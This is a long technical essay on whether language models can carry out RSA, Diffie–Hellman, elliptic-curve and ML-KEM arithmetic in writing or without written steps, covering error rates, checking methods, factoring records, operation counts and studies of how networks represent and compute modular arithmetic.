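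Casting out elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits from right to left, catches most shifts of one or three places. It misses the shift when the shifted number is a multiple of 11, as every partial product in the textbook example is.

A rough estimate is enough to detect that shift, since 132 × 77 must be near 10,000. In a longer multiplication, though, shifting one of the smaller partial products barely changes the total. Wrong answers are often close to the right ones anyway. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when a small model answered without writing out steps, its average error was 1.1%.

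Comparing sizes is more useful after the division. If a model subtracts 53 × 187 from 10,164 instead of 54 × 187, it gets 253, which passes casting out nines but is larger than the modulus, 187. gpt-oss-120b often caught this error itself. In square-and-multiply, the error affects the answer only if it occurs in the last line, because 253 and 66 lead to the same final remainder.

None of these checks detects a correct calculation with the wrong numbers. A model that copies 132 as 123 and then multiplies correctly will pass all of them.

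Decrypting the ciphertext checks the whole calculation, including the copying. If a model encrypts 88, decrypts the result and gets 88 back, both calculations are almost certainly right. But only the owner of the private key can do this, so a model writing to someone else cannot check its message this way. The check also takes more work than the encryption (seven multiplications compared with four in the textbook example), and a mismatch does not show which line is wrong. A match can also mislead, because the expected answer is already in the model's text and the model might write "88" whatever its working gives.

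Diffie–Hellman has no such reverse step, so a model can check its result only by repeating the calculation, preferably in a different order, or by exchanging a test message with the other party.

Repetition works best when the attempts are independent. Pai and Xian ran each arithmetic step three times in separate contexts and took the majority answer, which removed most of the mistakes in reduction. Counting the votes requires a program outside the model. If a model repeats a multiplication in the same text, its first answer is still in the context, and it may copy that answer instead of recalculating. Liu and colleagues add that repeated checks help much less when they miss the same errors.

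Their analysis also shows how good a check has to be. Suppose a calculation has N steps, the model checks each result before going on, and it may try each step up to R times. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability α, the chance of getting every step right is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

More attempts shrink ρᴿ but do not change α. If 2.2% of the 29 multiplications are wrong and casting out nines misses one wrong result in nine, α is about 0.25%. With enough retries, the chance of a fully correct calculation then rises from 52% to about 93%. The 93% estimate is optimistic because the check never catches shifts and the model can also make a mistake in the check. Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests restarted each calculation from the beginning, so they do not show whether a model would achieve this gain.

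A tester with ordinary software can do better than any of these checks by asking for every squaring and product on its own line and recomputing each line from the numbers the model actually used. This finds the first mistake and avoids counting its consequences as further errors. Pai and Xian also fed the first wrong value into an exact program. If the program then reaches the model's wrong answer, that one mistake explains the whole failure. A correct final answer after a faulty line suggests that the model recalled the answer or worked it out outside the visible steps.

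## From toy keys to secure keys

The textbook RSA modulus of 187 takes a few seconds to factor by hand. A 15-digit modulus, the longest size in the written arithmetic tests above, has only about 50 bits. To factor it, an eavesdropper would need to try divisors no larger than 32 million, which a laptop can do in under a second. A model could therefore do every step of RSA correctly at that size without keeping the message secret.

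### What attackers have broken

Much longer numbers can be factored almost as quickly. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), factors a 100-digit modulus in 1 minute 25 seconds on a consumer card and in 40 minutes on a small 25-watt board. A 155-digit (512-bit) modulus took about 700 GPU-hours, which anyone can rent.

An international team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) challenge number, in February 2020, using 2,700 core-years of computing on tens of thousands of machines (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. His write-up, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, describes the number field sieve, the best published method for large numbers.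 Before it appeared, Lu had joked that he used only paper and pencil, and Scientific American had guessed in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he tested primes one at a time. The factorisation took about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software.

In the same month, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of an 896-bit number. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Claude helped him adapt existing software to run on GPUs, and the factoring used up to 2,048 of them for 10 days. Neither record involved a faster algorithm, but Weis warned that old 1,024-bit keys are increasingly vulnerable to anyone with a large data centre. Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* estimates that factoring one takes between half a million and a million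 processor-years.

LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a record of 174 digits in December 2003. Weis's number has 270 digits, so the record has grown by about four digits a year. At that pace it would reach the 617 digits of a 2,048-bit modulus in about 80 years, although someone could find a better method at any time.

The discrete logarithm problem, which protects Diffie–Hellman, is about as hard as factoring. The team that factored RSA-250 also set a 795-bit discrete-logarithm record in 2019, reported in UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*. They found that it took roughly three times as much work as factoring a number of the same size, which is too small a difference to justify shorter keys.

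A key has 112 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² operations. NIST sets 112 bits as its minimum, which corresponds to a 2,048-bit modulus for RSA or Diffie–Hellman. For 128 bits, it recommends a 3,072-bit modulus or an elliptic curve of about 256 bits. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates Lu's 862-bit number at about 74 bits. By these ratings, a 2,048-bit key is 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times harder to break. Breaking one at Lu's prices would cost over 100 quadrillion dollars, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output. The ratings come from approximate formulas, so this figure is only a rough indication of scale.

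The ratings also hold only if people use RSA properly. Real systems add random padding to a message before encrypting it, whereas the worked example in the last section used the "textbook" method, which omits padding. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack that cuts the work against a 2,048-bit textbook key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. However, the attacker first has to get the key's owner to apply the private key to billions of chosen numbers, and a model doing the arithmetic in writing could never answer that many requests.

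### The December 2026 announcement

These sizes are secure only if nobody has a better attack. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 (RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus). No company had publicly claimed to have done so, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

OpenAI and Anthropic followed with their joint statement on Saturday 5 December, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies found the weaknesses in the mathematics itself, so updating particular programs would not fix them. They see no immediate threat to the public, but are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the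 findings do not break RSA-2048.

According to the statement, NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the new weaknesses are separate from Anthropic's theoretical work on lattice schemes, published days earlier. The Straits Times reports that the earlier work did lower the company's long-term confidence in two of the standards.

The post-quantum standards mainly replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, so the undisclosed weaknesses are probably in some form of one of those. This makes it risky to pick a scheme for a model purely because it needs the least arithmetic.

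### Counting the multiplications

The counts below are original calculations, not published measurements. They assume schoolbook multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and exclude additions, carries and copying.

A 2,048-bit Diffie–Hellman modulus has 617 decimal digits, and multiplying two numbers of that length takes 617², or about 380,000, single-digit multiplications. A 256-bit secret exponent requires about 256 squarings and, because half its bits are 1s on average, another 128 multiplications. Those 384 operations take about 146 million single-digit multiplications. Dividing each result by the modulus roughly doubles that, and each party does the whole calculation twice.

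An elliptic-curve scheme uses much shorter numbers. On the 255-bit curve that Langley and colleagues specify, the standard routine has 255 rounds with nine full multiplications each, and it ends with a division that takes about 265 more. That makes 2,560 multiplications of 77-digit numbers, or about 15 million digit products. Each party again does this twice.

A model that can multiply two four-digit numbers in a single step can treat a 77-digit number as 20 blocks. Each multiplication then takes 400 block products, which reduces the elliptic-curve total to about one million. The table gives the digit-by-digit and block counts for each operation, excluding any division by the modulus.

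| Operation | Full multiplications | Digit products | Four-digit block products |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption, 2,048-bit modulus, public exponent 65,537 | 17 | 6.5 million | 0.4 million |
| Elliptic curve, 255-bit, one operation | 2,560 | 15 million | 1 million |
| Diffie–Hellman, 2,048-bit modulus, one exponentiation | 384 | 146 million | 9 million |
| RSA decryption, 2,048-bit private exponent | 3,072 | 1.2 billion | 74 million |
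| Finding two 1,024-bit primes for an RSA key | 119,000 | 11 billion | 720 million |

RSA encryption takes the least computation because the usual public exponent, 65,537, is 2¹⁶ + 1, so encrypting a message takes only 16 squarings and one other multiplication. But a sender can use RSA only if somebody else has already made a key pair and can decrypt with it. Two unaided models would also have to generate the keys and decrypt, which take more computation.

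Better algorithms lower these counts, but not enough to change the conclusion. Karatsuba's method, which replaces some multiplications with additions, cuts the digit products in a 617-digit multiplication roughly tenfold. With only 20 blocks, it saves about 60%. Working in decimal also makes elliptic-curve arithmetic harder. The modulus is 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so software working in binary can reduce a product by multiplying its upper half by 19 and adding the result to the lower half. This shortcut doesn't work in decimal, where the modulus is a 77-digit number with no convenient form.

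### Finding primes

A 2,048-bit RSA key needs two secret primes of about 309 digits each. At that size roughly one number in 710 is prime, so finding each prime by testing odd numbers takes about 355 candidates on average.

Most candidates are easy to rule out because they have a small factor. Discarding multiples of every prime below 1,000 leaves about 58 candidates to test for each of the two primes. The usual test raises a small number, such as 2, to a power almost as large as the candidate and checks the remainder after dividing by the candidate. Each test takes 1,024 squarings of 309-digit numbers, or about 98 million digit products. Testing all 116 candidates therefore takes about 11 billion digit products, about 750 times as many as one elliptic-curve operation.

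A model might skip the search for primes and write down a long number that looks prime. If it reproduces a published prime, the number is useless as a secret. Otherwise, an odd 309-digit number has about a one in 355 chance of being prime and a one in three chance of being divisible by 3. If the model reveals its supposed primes, a tester can check them in seconds with an ordinary primality test. If it reveals only the modulus, a factoring program will often find a small factor at once. If the program finds none, the modulus could still have a factor of 40 or 50 digits that a longer search would uncover.

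### The count for ML-KEM-512

ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's lattice standard, works with numbers below 3,329, so it never multiplies numbers longer than four digits. The numbers come in lists of 256. Converting a list into a form that is easier to multiply takes 896 multiplications, multiplying two converted lists takes 640, and converting the result back takes 1,152.

- Making a key pair takes four conversions and four list multiplications, or 6,144 products.
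- Encrypting takes two conversions, six list multiplications and three conversions back, or 9,088.
- Decrypting takes 4,224. The recipient must then repeat the encryption to check that nobody has tampered with the message, which brings the total to 13,312.

The whole exchange comes to about 29,000 products, around a seventieth of what one party needs for an elliptic-curve exchange.

Hashing takes far more work. ML-KEM stretches short random seeds into long lists of numbers with a scrambling routine called Keccak, which it also uses to derive the final key. The two sides together typically run Keccak 79 times per exchange. Each run has 24 rounds of about 126 logical operations on 64-bit words, or about 3,024 operations, excluding the rotations that shift bits within a word. A model that handled each word as 16 hexadecimal digits would need about 48,000 single-digit operations per run and 3.8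 million for the exchange. These operations are simpler than multiplication, but one wrong bit changes about half of the output.

Removing the hashing and the recipient's repeat encryption would leave about 19,000 multiplications. The parties would then have to exchange a public table of 1,024 numbers and draw 2,304 small secret numbers directly, with exactly the right probabilities. Models are bad at drawing even one digit uniformly at random. The resulting scheme would also no longer be ML-KEM and would lose the standard's protection against altered messages.

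### How reliable each step must be

If errors are independent, a calculation of N steps has an even chance of success when (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.5, where p is the error rate per step. This gives p ≈ 0.69/N. For a million steps, p is just under 7 in 10 million, and a 90% chance of success would require about 1 in 10 million. For an even chance of completing the 146 million digit-by-digit multiplications in a Diffie–Hellman exponentiation without error, p would have to be about 5 in a billion.

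Measured accuracy is far too low for secure keys. Kreitner and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 97.8% of 15-digit multiplications right. Each of these takes 16 block products, so if the errors were spread evenly, about 0.14% of the block products were wrong. That rate is 2,000 times too high for the elliptic-curve calculation. At that rate, GPT-5 would get a single 77-digit multiplication right 57% of the time, and the calculation needs 2,560 correct ones in a row. Newer models are probably more accurate, but their error rate would have to be thousands of times lower.

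Copying alone causes errors at a similar rate. When Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b only copy numbers, the results implied an error in about 0.25% of steps.

The formula may also overestimate models' accuracy, because errors are not always independent. Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a plan and the numbers they needed, and had them keep a running total over many steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one response. But those steps were simple additions, and the computation here needs about a thousand times as many steps.

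Checking each result could make up much of the difference. Casting out nines would miss too many errors, but the same method works with a larger divisor. If a model splits a number into four-digit blocks and alternately adds and subtracts them, it gets the remainder on division by 10,001, and a check using that remainder misses a random error only about once in 10,000 times. If GPT-5 did 77-digit multiplications at the estimated 57% accuracy, checked each one this way and repeated the failures, its chance of getting all 2,560 right would rise from essentially zero to about 80%. This estimate leaves out the divisions and assumes that the check itself never goes wrong and that the model always copies the right numbers into the next line, but it suggests that a high error rate alone would not make the task impossible.

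### A million steps without an error

Language models have already completed a task of about this length. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly.

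The system split the puzzle into single moves and made a fresh request for each, giving the model only the current position and the instructions it needed. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more likely to be wrong.

Voting works very well when errors are independent. If each vote is wrong 0.2% of the time, a wrong answer reaches a three-vote lead first only about 8 times in a billion, even if all the wrong votes agree. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is below 1%. Voting might help less with arithmetic, because a model that misaligns two numbers once may misalign them in every vote. The puzzle also has a simple rule for finding the next move, which the researchers supplied.

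This arrangement counts as aided, because an ordinary program stored the position between requests, selected the model's next input and counted the votes. The program therefore served as memory outside the model's own text. It did not calculate the moves, and the result does show that a model's individual steps can be made reliable enough. In a key exchange, however, the program would also have to store the private key, and whoever ran the program could read it. A model could instead write several attempts in its own text and compare them, but the later attempts would not be independent of the first.

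### The length of the written work

The million block products in one elliptic-curve operation take as much work as 64,000 of Kreitner and colleagues' 15-digit multiplications. GPT-5 used 8,749 tokens on each multiplication, so the block products would take 560 million tokens at that rate. GPT OSS 120B used fewer tokens, and at its rate the total would be about 116 million. Both figures leave out the divisions, the second operation and any repeated attempts.

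GPT-5 could write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so the calculation would fill more than 4,000 responses. Several companies have offered models with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. Even a window of ten million tokens would hold less than a tenth of the shorter calculation.

A model that could multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps would need far fewer tokens. Each answer has up to eight digits, or three tokens at three digits per token, so writing every answer once would take about 3 million tokens, again not counting the divisions. For ML-KEM-512, the hashing alone takes the two sides a combined 239,000 or so operations on 64-bit words, which would come to about 1.9 million tokens if each result took eight. These totals are much closer to current limits, but they don't include any explanations, checks or corrections.

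At any point, an elliptic-curve calculation depends on only a few 77-digit numbers, each about 26 tokens long, so in principle a model could copy those forward and let its earlier working drop out of the context window. But the software running the model controls what drops out, and a single copying error would corrupt the rest of the calculation.

Testers can spot false successes by comparing the length of a model's visible work with the length of the full calculation. If a model returns a correct full-size result after a few thousand visible tokens, it has almost certainly used a tool, reasoned at length out of sight, recalled a published example or chosen an easy secret. With a base of 5 and a 2,048-bit modulus, any secret exponent up to about 880 gives a power smaller than the modulus, so the modulus has no effect and Eve can recover the secret with an ordinary logarithm. Testers should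 therefore check whether any small exponent produces the model's public value before counting the result as full-size.

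## Modular arithmetic with no written steps

If a model could multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, an elliptic-curve calculation would take a few million tokens instead of more than a hundred million. Unwritten arithmetic would also keep the private key out of the text. Some models can now multiply four-digit numbers this way with few errors, but they seem much worse at taking remainders, which modular arithmetic also requires.

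### Four-digit products

In July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* compared 13 models on the same 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, showed them ten solved examples and asked for only the final number. They also set 1,000 nested calculations, each with five to seven operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, whole-number division or remainder) on numbers between −99 and 99. The table shows the share of correct answers.

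| Model | Four-digit products | Nested calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 31.5% |
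| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

The two columns measure different abilities. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 independent products of single digits, so a network can compute many of them at once. In a nested calculation, an operation often needs the result of the one inside it. Qwen3.5-397B ranked first on multiplication but solved fewer than one in five of the nested problems. Square-and-multiply is also a chain of dependent steps, and a model's number of layers limits how many such steps it can carry out in one forward pass.

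The researchers warn against reading the scores as a ranking. They reached the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies hosting them, and could not control how each host ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through OpenRouter but 90.6% on the researchers' own machines, and it scored zero without the solved examples. With most models, the researchers could begin the reply with the word "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not allow this, so the researchers discarded any reply from these models that contained reasoning. Because models are more likely to reason about hard problems, the remaining replies may make these three look better than they are.

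Most models got more than 90% of three-digit products right, but the leading models could not do five-digit products. The study includes no five-digit scores, so it is unclear how far short GPT-5.5 fell. Nobody seems to have published results from the same test for the stronger models released since. Models are getting better at reasoning without visible steps, according to reports from late 2026, so the five-digit limit may already be out of date.

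Even the best of these scores is too low for a secure key. An elliptic-curve operation requires multiple 77-digit multiplications, each involving 400 four-digit products. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98.5% of four-digit products right will get all 400 right in a single multiplication about 0.2% of the time, and a model at 99.3% about 6% of the time.

### The remainder of an unwritten product

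The same study tested whether a model can take the remainder of a product that it never writes down. The instructions told the model to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a certain condition. To obey, the model had to check the condition before it wrote anything. These are the shares of qualifying problems on which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly wrote "N/A":

- 33.5% when the condition was that the product is odd (it leaves 1 on division by 2)
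- 8.7% when the product had to leave 2 on division by 3
- 0.3% when four times the product had to leave 5 on division by 7

None of these conditions requires computing the product. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so checking their last digits is enough. For division by 3, the model could use digit sums, as in casting out nines. The condition for 7 is that the product must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and there is no easy way to check this from the digits. The scores fall as the arithmetic gets harder.

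Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus 4.5 wrote the correct product 71.8% of the time in the ordinary test, so it got the last digit right at least that often, and the last digit shows whether the product is odd. Qwen3-235B got 69.6% of ordinary products right but never wrote "N/A" under any condition. Perhaps these models work out the last digit only when they reach it, which is too late to decide how to start the reply. They may also have trouble following an unusual instruction after ten ordinary examples. Adding content-free tokens before the answer raises some models' scores on both tests.

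The results therefore show that a model can be good at multiplying without written steps and still be unable to use a property of the product immediately. They do not measure how well it would reduce a number given in the prompt, or how often it could state a remainder instead of making a yes-or-no decision. The scores also count only problems that met the condition, so a model that always wrote "N/A" would get 100%. Encrypting with the textbook RSA modulus of 187 is harder in one respect, because each reduction has 187 possible results.

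### How a model represents numbers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers have found that parts of these lists behave like dials. On a dial with T positions, the number n is at the angle 2πn/T, and the model stores that angle's cosine and sine. The number 47 is at 7 on a dial with ten positions, at 47 on a dial with 100, and at "odd" on a dial with two. Several dials together can identify a number that no single dial can.

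Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, represents numbers using periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), different language models learn similar periodic representations. Ordinary addition can encourage this because, when a tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, each token of a sum is a sum modulo 1,000.

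A model may represent the remainders of its input numbers much more clearly than those of its results. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) used probes, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, on 12,000 additions of numbers below 1,000. After the model's ordinary training on arithmetic, the probes could already recover the last digits of the two inputs. They recovered the remainders of the sum much more accurately after the model had additional training with numerical targets.

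Dials based on ten make some remainders easy to compute, because the remainder on division by 10 or 100 is just the last digit or two. But none of these dials matches 187 or the elliptic-curve modulus 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so a general model needs another way to reduce its result modulo these numbers.

Finding the month six months after August is addition modulo 12. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does this by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, using its ordinary base-ten addition mechanism, and then converting 14 to February. It does so even though it represents months in a circle and could in principle move around that circle from August.

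They showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one question to another. When they copied the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about August into an ordinary addition made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model used the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

The conversion is the hard step for the model. The table shows its accuracy by the number of full cycles (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours) it had to remove from the sum.

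| Task | No cycle removed | One cycle removed | Two cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

When the model got a months question wrong, copying its activations into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so most of these errors came after the addition. Llama did worse still when asked directly for (a + b) mod k, with poor accuracy for most values of k from 2 to 100.

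Today's best models would surely score higher than Llama-3.1-8B, which is old and small, but RSA requires a much harder reduction than these questions do. The product 132 × 77 contains 54 full cycles of 187, and Llama's accuracy fell sharply when it had to remove just two.

### How products go wrong

A network can learn to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but it may need to see written steps early in training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on examples that at first included written steps. They removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and answer were left. The network got every test product right. When trained only on questions and answers, the same two-layer design and a 12-layer version both scored below 1%.

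To find each digit of a product, the network has to combine several pairs of input digits. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, and r is the carry, the rule for digit k is:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, where sₖ is the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

To compute the hundreds digit, for example, the network needs three products of digit pairs and the carry from the tens. Bai and colleagues found that its first layer stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the ones needed for each digit. The network that failed learned the digits at both ends but never the four in the middle, which depend on the most pairs.

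The successful network had one advantage over a general model. It read and wrote numbers with the units digit first, so it could work out the carries as it went, as people do on paper. A general model normally writes the highest digit first, so it has to allow for carries from digits it has not yet written.

The successful network arranged the ten digits on two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. It thus represented each digit's parity and its remainder when divided by 5, which together identify the digit. If a model has separate representations like these, it could get one wrong and still get the other right.

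Bolton and colleagues found errors of this kind in October 2026. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, with no room to write out steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. It wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the correct parity (odd or even). Random wrong digits would have the correct parity only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

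Other models showed the pattern weakly or not at all. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The Llama and Gemma models were at chance, and they got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder ones. The dial explanation remains a hypothesis because Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers and did not look inside them.

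At the other end of the number, errors mostly came from carrying. Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) explains similar errors in addition as noise near a carry boundary. In 347 + 652, for example, the last two columns add up to 99, just short of the 100 needed for a carry. A model that slightly overestimates that sum will carry and answer 1,099 instead of 999.

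This explanation did not fit the multiplication errors, which were not concentrated near the boundaries. Carries in multiplication are larger and more varied. In 99 × 99, the tens column produces a carry of 17, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

Taking the remainder hides how close a wrong product was. For 132 × 77, the correct remainder on division by 187 is 66. If the product's tens digit is too high by two, the remainder is 86, and if its first digit is too high by one, the remainder is 155. A tester who sees only the remainder cannot tell a small arithmetic slip from a guess.

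### Networks trained for modular arithmetic

Small networks can do modular arithmetic perfectly when researchers train them on one operation and one modulus. For addition modulo 113, a network can represent each number as an angle on a dial with 113 positions and add the two angles. A sum that passes the top of the dial wraps around to the remainder, so the network doesn't need the separate reduction step that Llama performs so poorly on.

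Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that a one-layer network turns modular multiplication into addition. To illustrate with a small modulus, the successive powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17, 16 and so on when divided by 23. In this list, 10 is third and 20 is fifth. Since 3 + 5 = 8, their product modulo 23 is the eighth entry, 16. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 200 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

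Nguyen's network did this for 113, using powers of 3. If α and β are the positions of the two inputs in the list of powers and γ is the position of a possible answer, the network gives that answer a score of roughly:

Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112)

The sum runs over four values of k (2, 8, 47 and 56), and Aₖ is the weight of each. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer, while the terms partly cancel for wrong answers. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and had memorised them after about 500 passes through the data, but it still failed on new pairs. It suddenly learned the general rule between 9,000 and 14,000 passes, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking, and then got all the unseen pairs right.

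The positions in the list are discrete logarithms. The network can use them because it needs positions for only 112 numbers. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the same method would need positions for more than 10⁶⁰⁰ numbers, and anyone who could calculate them could break a Diffie–Hellman exchange. This method therefore cannot scale to a secure key.

Other small networks have learned similar tables. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks learned multiplication modulo 97 faster than addition, so multiplication is not always harder to learn. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes a one-layer network that learned the whole multiplication table modulo 165. Because 165 is the product of 3, 5 and 11, it resembles an RSA modulus more than a prime does. Numbers that share a factor with the modulus have no discrete logarithm, so the network cannot rely on logarithms alone.

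### Modular exponentiation in small networks

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer network to compute aᵇ mod c directly. The base and exponent could be as large as a million, but the modulus was between 1 and 100. In one example, the network has to find the remainder when 750,178 to the power 996,884 is divided by 95 (the answer is 1). The best version got about 80% of the test problems right.

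A network trained on evenly spread bases and exponents reached only 13% accuracy, but this rose to 80% when smaller numbers appeared more often in the training examples. Accuracy improved in sudden jumps. For the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, it went from 20% to 100% within 25 rounds of training, which suggests that the network had learned something the multiples of 23 have in common.

The task contains fewer distinct problems than it appears to, because only the remainder of the base matters and the powers of any number soon start to repeat. By a rough count, the 100 moduli allow at most about 340,000 distinct problems, and the network saw hundreds of millions of examples. It could have memorised many of the answers, although it still had to work out which problem each pair of six-digit numbers represented.

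Nguyen also reports a preliminary result in which a two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ mod 41, but does not yet know how the network computes it. Both experiments used moduli smaller than the textbook 187.

In an earlier attempt at modular multiplication, Lauter, Li and colleagues (*Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, 2024) gave each network examples of numbers multiplied by one fixed secret number, with prime moduli from 83 to 293. The networks memorised the examples for the smallest primes but mostly scored 0% on new inputs. Lauter and colleagues took this as evidence that the problem is hard to learn.

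Later results suggest that the 2024 networks failed partly because of how they were trained. Each network saw only one multiplier, which gave it at most a few hundred examples. Training also ended after 5,000 passes, or sooner if the error on held-out examples kept rising. Nguyen's network was still failing on new pairs after 5,000 passes and began to succeed only thousands of passes later. The two experiments used different networks and different ways of writing numbers, so more training might not have helped the 2024 networks.

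### Small networks and general models

Unlike these networks, a general model has to work with whatever modulus appears in the prompt, probably one it was not trained on. It also receives large numbers split into several tokens, whereas Nguyen's network had a single token for each number.

RSA makes training in advance especially difficult because every key has a new modulus. Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes often use shared, published moduli, so a developer could train a network for one of those moduli. But the network would need a method that works without a table of every number, such as multiplying and dividing digit by digit. Bai and colleagues' network multiplied four-digit numbers this way but did not do the division.

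The experiments with small networks show that the basic design of a language model can support modular arithmetic in a few layers, including exponentiation with tiny numbers. They are weak evidence about what a chatbot can do when a user gives it a new modulus. The remainder test on Opus 4.5 and the calendar questions are more relevant to that, and both suggest that chatbots are weak at modular reduction.

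### Testing a model without written steps

A tester can measure unwritten modular arithmetic directly, using fresh numbers and ordinary software to check the answers.

1. Switch off reasoning, ask for the number alone, and look at how many tokens the provider reports. If the count is much higher than the answer needs, the model has probably reasoned out of sight.
2. Test multiplication, reduction and the combination separately. For 132, 77 and 187, ask for 132 × 77, then in a new session for the remainder of 10,164, and in another for the remainder of 132 × 77.
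3. Use several moduli. Ten and 100 test only whether the model gets the last digits right, so include numbers such as 97 and 187. Score problems separately if the product is already smaller than the modulus, because they need no reduction.
4. Compare the score with the best fixed guess. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, so a model that always answers 0 for the remainder modulo 2 would score 75%.
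5. Count a reply that contains working as a failure to follow the instructions, and report how many there were. Dropping these replies can leave mostly easy problems.

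## How much sequential work one forward pass can do

More training might make a model better at arithmetic it doesn't write out, but it cannot add layers. Within one forward pass, each layer does a huge number of small calculations in parallel, using only results from the layers below it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt increases the amount of parallel work but not the number of layers that information passes through.

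The number of steps that must run one after another is therefore what matters for cryptography. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds, because a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. Squaring a number ten times also takes ten rounds, but each round contains only one multiplication, so there are no others to assign to extra processors.

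### Constant-depth threshold circuits

Theorists study this question using circuits, in which simple gates pass signals from input to output without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, which corresponds to the running time on an ideal computer that can do any number of operations in parallel (*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, 2021). A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A problem is "shallow", or in the class TC⁰, if threshold circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

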